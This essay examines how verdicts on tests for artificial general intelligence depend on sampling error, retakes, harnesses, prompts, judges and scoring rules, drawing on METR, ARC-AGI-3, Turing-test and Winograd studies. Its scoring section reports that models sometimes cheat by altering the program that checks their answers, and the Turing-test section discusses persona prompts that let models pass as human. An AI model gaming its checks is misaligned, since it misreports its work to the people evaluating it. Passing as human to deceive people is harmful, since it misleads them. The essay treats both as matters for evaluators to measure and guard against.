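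Mappouras partly answers this in the podcast, where he says that even the word "general" sometimes feels redundant to him, and that what we want to know is whether a system is truly intelligent. In his view, a person can be good at mathematics and bad at physics, and one flash of genius in either would be enough to show intelligence. This is a reasonable account of creativity but a poor one of general intelligence as most people use the term, because it drops the requirement of breadth.

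### The Lovelace test and the Turing-AGI test

Marks prefers the Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything. As Marks describes it, a computer is creative if its output goes beyond what its programmer intended or can explain. He admits that the test is hard to apply to a language model, because someone would have to search all its training data to make sure an idea was not already there.

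Mappouras objects that a designer who set out to build a creative machine could hardly call its creativity unintended. He also objects that the test has no rule for how much information a machine may receive before its result counts as explained. If a machine saw the apple fall and produced a theory of gravity, a critic could say that it merely found a pattern in what it saw. Mappouras's version is better on this point because new abilities are expected to come from old information, and an examiner can check the task. But both tests require someone to know what was in the training data.

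*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a more practical test, the Turing-AGI test. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, which is either an AI system or a skilled professional. The candidate uses a computer with internet access and ordinary software. It might, for example, train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng keeps the task secret until the test begins so that developers cannot tune a system to it.

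Ng allows the training and feedback that Mappouras forbids, and he uses the human benchmark that Mappouras wants to avoid. But he doesn't have to know what a model saw in training. A system that had read a million call-centre transcripts could still pass, because Ng wants to know whether it can do the job. He would welcome a result in which every system failed, because he thinks it would reduce hype about AGI. A pass would be harder to interpret, because Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a judge who sets one job learns mainly how well the system does that job. He does not say how many jobs or judges a verdict would need.

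## Chance and repeated attempts near the pass mark

A test with many items depends less on luck than the single success that Mappouras asks for, but chance still decides many verdicts on systems close to the pass mark. An examiner can use only some of the suitable items, and the system might score higher or lower on a different selection. Most language models also generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve an item on one run and miss it on the next.

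### Systems just above and just below the mark

A system's *true rate*, *p*, is the share of all the items the examiner could have used that the system would solve. If the examiner picks *n* of them at random, the system's score will typically differ from *p* by about the *standard error*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose a test has 100 items and a pass mark of 80, and the capability threshold is a true rate of 80%. A system with a true rate of 78% lacks the capability. Its standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/100) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points, about twice its distance from the mark. The line between failing and passing runs at 79.5, halfway between the highest fail and the lowest pass. That is 1.5 points, or 0.36 standard errors, above the system's average. On a bell curve about 36% of results lie beyond that line, so the system gets a false pass more than a third of the time. A system with a true rate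 of 82% has the capability, but by the same calculation it gets a false fail about 26% of the time. (The exact probabilities differ from these by less than one percentage point.)

| True rate | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict, 100 items | Wrong verdict, 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Fail | 2% | Almost never |
| 78% | Fail | 36% | 18% |
| 82% | Pass | 26% | 13% |
| 90% | Pass | Almost never | Almost never |

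Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error, and here it also halves the risk of a wrong verdict. The examiner would need about 1,200 items to cut the 78% system's chance of a false pass to 5%. The 100-item test is adequate for the systems in the top and bottom rows.

These figures assume that the items are independent, which is rarely true when several questions share one passage or piece of code. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such groups. On popular benchmarks, these can be more than three times as large as those from the simple formula. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent items, a threefold increase means that 100 grouped items provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, re-analysed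 a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant. A pass mark set in one of those gaps would pass one system and fail the other, even though their scores did not differ significantly.

### Retakes and the best run

If the 78% system takes five independent tests, each with new items, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. Its best score will average about 83, so a developer who publishes only the best run will typically report a score three points above the pass mark for a system whose expected score is two points below it. This can happen without dishonesty. A team may try five versions of a prompt and keep the one that worked, or five companies may test their systems and only the successful ones announce their results.

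Reruns on the same items raise the chance of a pass by less, because every run uses the same selection, whether it happens to be easy or hard. Suppose the 78% system always solves 70% of the possible items, never solves 14%, and has an even chance on the other 16%. Its score on a given set of 100 items will typically vary by only about 2 points from run to run. Its chance of at least one pass in five reruns is about 58%. If it gave identical answers every time, the chance would stay at 36%.

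The small variation between reruns can also make a score look more precise than it is. Averaging hundreds of reruns would measure the system's performance on those 100 items very accurately, but the standard error for its true rate would fall only from 4.1 points to 3.6. The examiner needs more items to reduce it further. Even so, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models, according to *evalci*.

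### Once in several tries, or every time

When a system attempts the same task several times, testers must also decide how often it has to succeed to count as able to do the task. Researchers often report *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, which corresponds to the "any" rule. A stricter measure, corresponding to the "all" rule, is the chance of success in all *k*. For a system with a 0.8 chance of success on each of five independent tries, *pass@k* is 99.97% and the stricter measure is 33%.

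Real systems tend to be more consistent on a given task than they would be if every task had the same chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each attempt at a mixed task, it will solve about 66% of all the tasks at least once in five tries, and about 34% every time. With an even chance on every task, those figures would be 97% and 3%. An overall success rate of 50% is therefore not enough to predict how much retries will help.

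The right measure for a verdict depends largely on whether someone can easily recognise a success. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can discard 99 bad proofs and keep the good one, but a passenger in a driverless car needs every journey to be safe. "Can do the task" could mean succeeding once in many tries or succeeding reliably, so a claim of general intelligence should state how many tries the system had and who picked out the successful one.

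### "Not significantly different from humans"

Some tests compare a system with people instead of using a fixed mark. If the system passes whenever the difference is not statistically significant, a small study is easier to pass than a large one. Suppose interrogators judge real people to be human in 70% of games and a machine in 55%. With 200 games for each, the difference will be significant about 88% of the time, so the machine will usually fail. With 25 games for each, the difference will be significant only about 20% of the time, so the machine will usually pass, even though it is no harder to recognise.

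An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the machine and people perform similarly. The examiner chooses the largest gap that would be too small to matter, say 10 percentage points, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap between the machine and people. The machine passes only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10. Regulators use the same reasoning for generic medicines, whose makers must show that the body absorbs them much as it absorbs the original drug.

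If passing requires the whole interval for the gap between machine and human scores to lie within 10 points of zero, a small study makes passing harder. With 25 games each and scores of about 70%, the interval extends more than 20 points either side of the observed gap, so a machine could not pass even if it scored the same as the people. With 360 games each, a machine that truly matched people at 70% would pass about 80% of the time. If only a shortfall matters, the examiner can check just the lower end of the interval and use a somewhat smaller study. The examiner still has to justify choosing 10 points rather than 5.

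### What success rate to require

METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), show how much can depend on the required success rate. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

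METR (2026) gives the curve's formula in a note on its statistical choices. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* gives *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is small, the curve is shallow and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

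On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. The same curve could therefore be used to claim that the model does tasks of nearly five hours or that it can't be trusted with half an hour's work. Taken literally, the curve's formula puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

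METR has since enlarged the suite and published newer pairs:

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 2 h 53 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Enlarged | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Enlarged | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

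Changing the required success rate can reverse the order of two models. If the pass mark were a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would pass and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would fail. If it were 80% on 30-minute tasks, the verdicts would be reversed. The order of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reverses in the same way.

However, the differences at 80% are small, and a gap of a few minutes may mean very little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. In that range, a slight improvement in a model could therefore lengthen its horizon a great deal.

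The 50% horizons are uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026). But Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite, so it had too few failures to show where its ability ended. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

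If the pass mark had been a 50% horizon of eight hours, roughly a working day, Opus 4.6 would have passed with 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, the model's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, below the pass mark. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks and attributed most of the drop to its strong results on a handful of them.

The same note also describes how better results can lower a score. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had actually failed. This made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. If the pass mark had been a 50% horizon of ten hours, the better results would have changed the verdict from pass to fail.

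The human times are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that including this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28–47%. According to METR (2026), the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how scorers treat attempts to cheat. The doubling time of the horizons is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether one of them has passed a particular threshold.

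### Allowing an undecided verdict

An examiner can report an interval with every score. On the 100-item test, a score of 80 has a 95% interval of roughly 72 to 88, which shows that the verdict could have been the opposite.

The examiner can also add an "undecided" band around the mark. On the same test, a score of 87 or more could count as a pass, 73 or less as a fail, and anything between as undecided. A system exactly at the threshold would then have about a 5% chance each of passing and failing. The 78% system's chance of a false pass would drop from 36% to under 2%, but its result would be undecided about 84% of the time. With 400 items, the band would shrink to scores between about 77% and 83%.

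If a system's result is undecided, the examiner can give it more items and pool the results with the earlier ones. An authority that has to decide immediately can treat "undecided" as a fail if false passes do more harm than false fails, or as a pass if they do less.

The rules must also fix the number of attempts in advance and require the developer to report all of them. Pooling the attempts uses all the evidence. If the rules count only the best of five, the mark should be higher to offset the extra chances. If each attempt used new items and the mark were 84 instead of 80, the 78% system would have about a 37% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, almost the same as its chance of passing a single attempt at the original mark.

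## How test conditions change the verdict

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two set-ups, using the same model, games and scoring formula, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. That gap is too large to blame on chance. The main difference was the harness, the software that handles a model's memory, tools and prompts during a test. With a pass mark of 80%, Astra would have failed in one set-up and passed in the other, so a report that it passed is incomplete unless it describes the set-up.

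Other conditions can matter just as much. In a recent Turing test, a different prompt turned a clear fail into a clear pass. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do varies more than twentyfold depending on the rule for scoring cheating.

### What the two harnesses keep

At each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model receives the game state as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and replies with one action. A game takes many turns, so a model that loses track of what it has learned will waste actions relearning it.

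The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's model. It carries forward the notes a model writes in its replies, but not the private reasoning it does before replying. Suppose a model works out that a gate opens only when two blocks match. Unless it writes this rule in its reply, it may have to work it out again at the next turn.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After each action, the harness discarded the model's reasoning and kept only a record of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids.

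The Provider Adapter harness uses two features designed by the model's developer. It keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders cannot read. When the conversation gets long, it condenses the older part instead of deleting it, which developers call *compaction*. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

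| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores with the Standard harness and very little with the Adapter. Even with the Standard harness, scores didn't rise steadily with effort, as Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Some of this unevenness may be luck, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average.

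Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. This is slightly puzzling, because the Adapter should have little private reasoning to keep when reasoning is turned off. Perhaps most of the gain at that setting came from better access to earlier turns.

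The harness also affected the cost. At maximum effort, the run cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $17,332 with the Adapter. Lower effort made the runs more expensive, up to $48,090 at medium effort with the Standard harness, because Astra needed more actions to finish the games. If the rules had allowed $20,000 per run, Astra could have completed the Adapter runs from medium to maximum effort, but none of the Standard runs at those effort levels.

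### Pass marks that reverse the verdict

Astra's score of 62.7% depends on which levels it completed and how many actions it took, so it isn't the share of games that Astra solved. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline (a typical successful player's number of actions) by the system's number of actions and squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels get zero, and later levels count for more. A system could score about 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and getting stuck in others.

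With any pass mark from 63% to 96%, Astra passes with one harness and fails with the other, whatever the reasoning effort. That range includes 85%, the mark ARC Prize set for the grand prize in its earlier competitions. The benchmark's own standard is harder to apply. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human action efficiency, averaged over all the private games. With the Adapter, Astra just missed this standard if it means a score of 100%, but probably met it if it means needing no more actions than the baseline on average.

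The pass mark could be lowered to the average human tester's score. OpenAI estimates that score at 48%, which is low because many testers gave up or wasted moves. At that mark, Astra passes at every effort level with the Adapter, but only at the three highest with the Standard harness.

However, OpenAI's estimate is for the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on its private games. ARC Prize's paper says the private games are much harder, but its current testing policy says the public ones are. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones with the official harness, which fits the paper better. The 48% is therefore only a rough guide to how people would do on the games Astra played.

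### Comparable conditions or normal use

ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to make scores comparable between companies. Every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. If each company supplied its own harness, a higher score might only mean that the company had better harness engineers.

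ARC Prize also wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it. It asked researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize has also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. A pass with that harness would not be evidence that the model connected to it is intelligent.

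OpenAI argues that a test should resemble normal use. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and they run that way in ChatGPT and Codex. When OpenAI turned on both features for Sol, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in settings that suit its models, but it is right that a test without them measures a system few of its customers use.

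The human baseline also supports OpenAI's side. ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for people and machines, and the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier without having to write it down. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions people played under.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded by distinguishing the Duke harness from OpenAI's settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

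This rule is sensible, although the boundary between a model and its harness can move. ARC Prize's paper gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps. Outside researchers first added it to models, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. If OpenAI made compaction automatic for every request, the Standard harness might include it without any change to ARC Prize's code. Astra's official score could then rise even though customers would get the same system as before.

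The choice of harness should depend on the claim. A comparison of two models should use the same harness for both, or at least settings that treat them equally well. A test of whether a product can do a job should run the product as it will be used. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system's ability to learn, so a general-purpose memory seems a fair part of the system to include. The Standard score still reveals a weakness, because Astra could write any notes it liked and its notes were not good enough.

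People also compare scores from different harnesses without noticing. Constantin reports that many people, as well as The Next Web, which published her article, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's claim in July that Sol had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 38.3% against 30.2%, has a similar problem. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's own settings, while Opus 5's came from the official test.

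Astra's score depended on the model as well as the harness, which Constantin's title credits. Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same memory features, though on different games. Astra was also far ahead of Sol when both used the Standard harness. Good memory features helped both models a great deal, but did not bring Sol near a pass mark of 85%.

### The prompt in a Turing test

A prompt can affect a verdict as much as a harness can. Jones and Bergen, whose two-party experiments gave GPT-4 its disputed pass, have since run the three-party game. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how an interrogator chats with two witnesses at once on a split screen, knowing that one is a person and the other a machine. After five minutes the interrogator has to decide which is the person. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments.

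The machine was one of four systems: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen tested the first two with and without a *persona prompt*, an instruction to adopt a particular human character and conversational style.

| System | Chosen as the human, with persona prompt | Chosen as the human, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |

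If the pass mark is 50%, the rate expected by chance, GPT-4.5 passes with the persona and fails without it. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they chose the real person. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from 50%. Even without their personas, both models would reach the 30% mark that people took from Turing's prediction.

Interrogators chose ELIZA, a very simple program, over a real person in 23% of games, and GPT-4o in 21%. ELIZA's score makes the results without a persona look worse. According to the paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reprints, the two newer models did not consistently do better than ELIZA and GPT-4o when they had no persona.

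GPT-4o scored low here, though the same model reached 77% in the two-party game. In this format, interrogators had to prefer the machine to a real person. But the players had also changed, and probably the prompt, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the format.

The pass is arguably partly the work of whoever wrote the persona prompt. Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. An ordinary human participant needs no such instructions. Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3 would not allow a prompt written specially for the test.

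A machine that follows a persona prompt is still imitating a person, which is what the imitation game tests. The 73% result with a persona prompt is therefore the right figure for the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for human, because anyone who wants to deceive people with it can write such a prompt too. The 36% result without one is more relevant to whether GPT-4.5 can work out for itself how to pass for human. Finding a prompt that brings out a model's best performance is part of *elicitation*. If testers do too little of it, a model may fail a test it could have passed.

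### Judges and duration

Jones and Bergen ran the test with two groups, undergraduates at UC San Diego and people from Prolific. The students did slightly better overall. The researchers suggest this may be because the students had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about campus details and other shared experiences.

A small difference of this sort would hardly matter for GPT-4.5, which was 23 points above the mark, but it could easily matter for LLaMa, which was only six points above. If every interrogator and human witness had gone to the same school, interrogators would probably have done even better, although the models would have been no worse at conversation. A general claim such as "people cannot tell the machine from a person" therefore needs to be tested with several groups of judges, preferably including some who know what language models tend to get wrong.

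A third study extended the games to fifteen minutes. Interrogators chose two models with persona prompts as the human in 56% and 59% of games, which answers the complaint that five minutes is too short to expose a machine. These rates are lower than GPT-4.5's 73%, and the extra time may be part of the reason, but confirming this would require testing the same model with the same kinds of judges at both lengths. Fifteen minutes is still short. Interrogators mostly judged witnesses by style and by social and emotional behaviour, and a week of working together would give them much more evidence.

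The headline in Neuroscience News mentions neither the persona nor the time limit. The result applies to particular models given a particular kind of prompt, in five- or fifteen-minute text conversations with students and paid online participants. The result is still impressive, and people who chat with strangers online should probably worry about it, as Jones says, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 would pass without instructions or against a panel of experienced judges.

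### How the scoring rules treat the same behaviour

Two testers can score the same run differently. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A model cheats if it gets the test to record a success without doing the work the task was meant to require, for instance by changing the program that checks its answer.

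A scorer can count a run like this as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Each step should normally raise the estimate, and each choice has its own problem:

- Counting it as a failure gives no credit for work that the model might have managed honestly.
- Leaving it out sounds neutral, but a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck. The scorer would then be removing tasks that the model would have failed.
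- Counting it as a success rewards the model for something that an employer would regard as not having done the job.

When a model completes a task by exploiting a loophole, it seems best to score the result as a failure by default if the verdict is about whether the system can do useful work. The scorer can then close the loophole and repeat the task to see whether the model can complete it without it.

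The range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours includes several plausible pass marks. If the mark is an eight-hour working day, Sol passes on all three estimates. If it is a 40-hour working week, Sol fails on the lowest estimate and passes on the other two. If it is a working month of about 170 hours, Sol passes only on the highest estimate. The estimates probably differ so much because Sol, like Opus 4.6, was near the limit of METR's tasks.

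Partial credit raises a similar problem. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. To turn 72.6% into a verdict, a reader has to know whether unfinished tasks earn credit. If only finished tasks earn credit, Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. If a half-done task earns half a point, Astra could have finished anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6% of them.

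Whether a test should give partial credit depends on the work. A tax return with one wrong figure may be worse than no tax return, so a test of form-filling should probably require the whole form to be right. But a model that sorts nine-tenths of a messy folder still saves someone most of an afternoon. Partial credit also lets researchers see improvement before a model can finish any task, which makes it useful for tracking progress but rather risky as a basis for concluding that a system "can do" a job.

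The time allowed matters on OSWorld 2.0 too. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. A one-hour limit on each attempt would probably cut Sol off on many tasks and widen the gap between the two scores. That limit would be fair in a test of whether a model can work fast enough for an office, but less fair in a test of whether it can do the work at all.

ARC Prize's choice to square action counts can also change the verdict. Without squaring, a system that needed 26% more actions than the baseline on every level would score about 79% instead of 62.7%. If the pass mark were 75%, squaring alone would turn its pass into a fail. ARC Prize squares the counts because it thinks inefficient solutions would otherwise get too much credit. This is reasonable for a test of learning efficiency.

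### What to fix before the test

*Reasoning Is More Than the Model* describes AlphaDiana, a system for testing AI agents with different models and harnesses. It standardises these along with the benchmarks, working environments, scoring programs, budgets and logs. Even a simpler test leaves some of these choices open. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The questions and answers never change, but popular testing programs introduce the questions with different instructions and can use different sampling settings, which control how random a model's answers are.

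To make a verdict checkable, the report needs to state at least the following, and the testers need to have decided all of it before they saw any results:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort and its sampling settings
- the full prompt, and whether its writer had seen the test
- what the harness keeps between steps, what it deletes and which tools it provides
- the limits on time, actions and money, and what happens to a run that reaches one
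- who the judges and the human comparison group are, what they are told and paid, and how long they have
- how scorers treat unfinished work, technical failures and cheating
- the set of tasks, the number of runs and the pass mark

Jones and Bergen preregistered their two main experiments, meaning they publicly recorded their plan before collecting data. Readers can therefore check whether they changed the plan after seeing the results.

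ARC Prize changed its rules on harnesses. It wrote in the April 2026 version of its paper that the official leaderboard would not use one, but after OpenAI's criticism in July, it reported Astra's results with two harnesses. The change was reasonable, and ARC Prize labelled each score clearly. Still, two people who had bet in the spring on "85% on ARC-AGI-3" could now disagree about who won, because their bet did not specify a harness.

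ARC Prize publishes its testing code, the settings for each model and a replay of every game, so outsiders can watch what Astra did. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, but every cost quoted above for Astra is higher. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, Astra might have left many games unfinished with either harness. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of its metrics after Astra's launch, so a report should carry a date and keep its earlier versions available.

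A proper statement of the best result might be "GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort and with the Provider Adapter harness, scored 99.9% in one run on ARC Prize's semi-private games, where the pass mark was 85%." All of this is on record except the pass mark. ARC Prize had used 85% in earlier competitions but had not announced it as the mark for this test.

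## Passing through narrow skill

A system can pass under fair and fully reported conditions and still lack the capability, because there is usually more than one way to get the right answers. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls it a logical fallacy to infer from a correct answer how a system found it. A student with the answer key can get the same answers as one who knows the subject. A pass can still be good evidence of the capability if every other way of passing is unlikely, so examiners need to know those other ways.

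### Four routes to a false pass

If test questions or close copies of them are in a model's training data, the model can repeat memorised answers without working them out. Some of this overlap exists for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a program has to identify what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six of the 1,322 sentences in a larger collection used to train programs reappear in the test in a very similar form. The usual version of the test has 273 sentences, so these six could add about two percentage points to a score. That matters only near the pass mark, but contamination can be much worse when a test has been public for years.

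A developer can also train a system on the type of item in the test, without using any of the actual items. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the team that won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles described below, generated more than 100,000 practice puzzles for its system. The puzzles in the final test were new to the system, but it had practised the type thoroughly. People also prepare for tests this way. Roitblat cites a figure from the College Board, which runs the SAT, that 20 hours of practice raise a student's score by 115 points.

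People who build a special-purpose program do the difficult part of the work and leave the machine a narrow task. Roitblat's example is a program for Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of six drawings and has to say what the drawings in one group have in common that those in the other lack. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev turned this open-ended puzzle into a multiple-choice question, so that the program only had to choose which of two pictures belonged with the first group. He also trained it on a million images built from 24 basic kinds of shape. The program did a passable job on the multiple-choice version.

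Finally, an item can contain a cue that gives the answer away. In one Winograd sentence, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together, without any knowledge of trees or storms. Researchers found cues of this kind in 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

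The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a better test than Turing's. He named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis, in which city councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers take "they" to mean the councillors, but the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

Every Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, which differ by only a word or two but have different answers. Both must sound natural. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from the meaning of single words, such as a sentence about women and pills in which "they" are pregnant, or from words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast".

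The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks a question with two possible answers. Any hint that does not depend on the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences. A program that always chooses the nearest noun, for example, will therefore be right half the time on average, while people are right about 95% of the time.

The sentences seemed to need common sense because people use it to understand them. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, a reader needs to know something about containers to see that "it" is the trophy. Other schemas involve stacking sacks of potatoes, or how someone should feel towards a person who paid for his education. Levesque and his colleagues assumed that a program would also need to know such things and be able to reason with them, and that a program that knew this much would know a good deal more.

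For some years the test looked very hard. Six programs entered a 2016 contest with 60 pronoun questions, taken mostly from existing books and articles. The best scored 58%, which is not clearly better than guessing, since the standard error with 60 questions is about 6 points. Most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones.

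Researchers then took language models trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on pronoun questions. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019. Another group reached 90.1% in November, just above the 90% that Metaculus's question about AGI requires.

Elazar and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt this progress in *Back to Square One* (2021): lenient scoring, leftover cues in the sentences, and knowledge the models had picked up from their large training sets. The models did much worse when the team changed the task, training and scoring to account for these problems.

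Kocijan and colleagues accept that the challenge failed as a test of common sense, although it was easy for people and easy to score. Their admission carries some weight because two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped to create it. They draw four lessons:

- A test that stands in for a much larger ability needs a solid argument connecting the two, and theirs was not solid enough.
- A machine may not solve a problem in the way people do, even if no other way is obvious.
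- The items should cover the whole ability. Only one schema involved reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs, and hardly any involved crafts or farming.
- Tests that are easy to score are often less conclusive. The organisers did not ask for explanations because they had no clear way to mark them.

Others had predicted this problem. Douglas Hofstadter, known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve the test, which is roughly what happened.

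These results show that a program could do well on the schemas without reliable common sense, but they don't show that current models lack it, because Kocijan and colleagues wrote before those models existed. The researchers also say that the experiments in *Back to Square One* covered only models trained specifically for the task, so the results may not apply to later models that solved the schemas without such training.

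### Block's lookup table and two replies

*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) sets out the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 argument about the most extreme narrow machine. Suppose programmers write down a sensible reply to every possible sequence of messages in an hour-long conversation, based on what a fictional Aunt Bertha would say. The machine just looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them.

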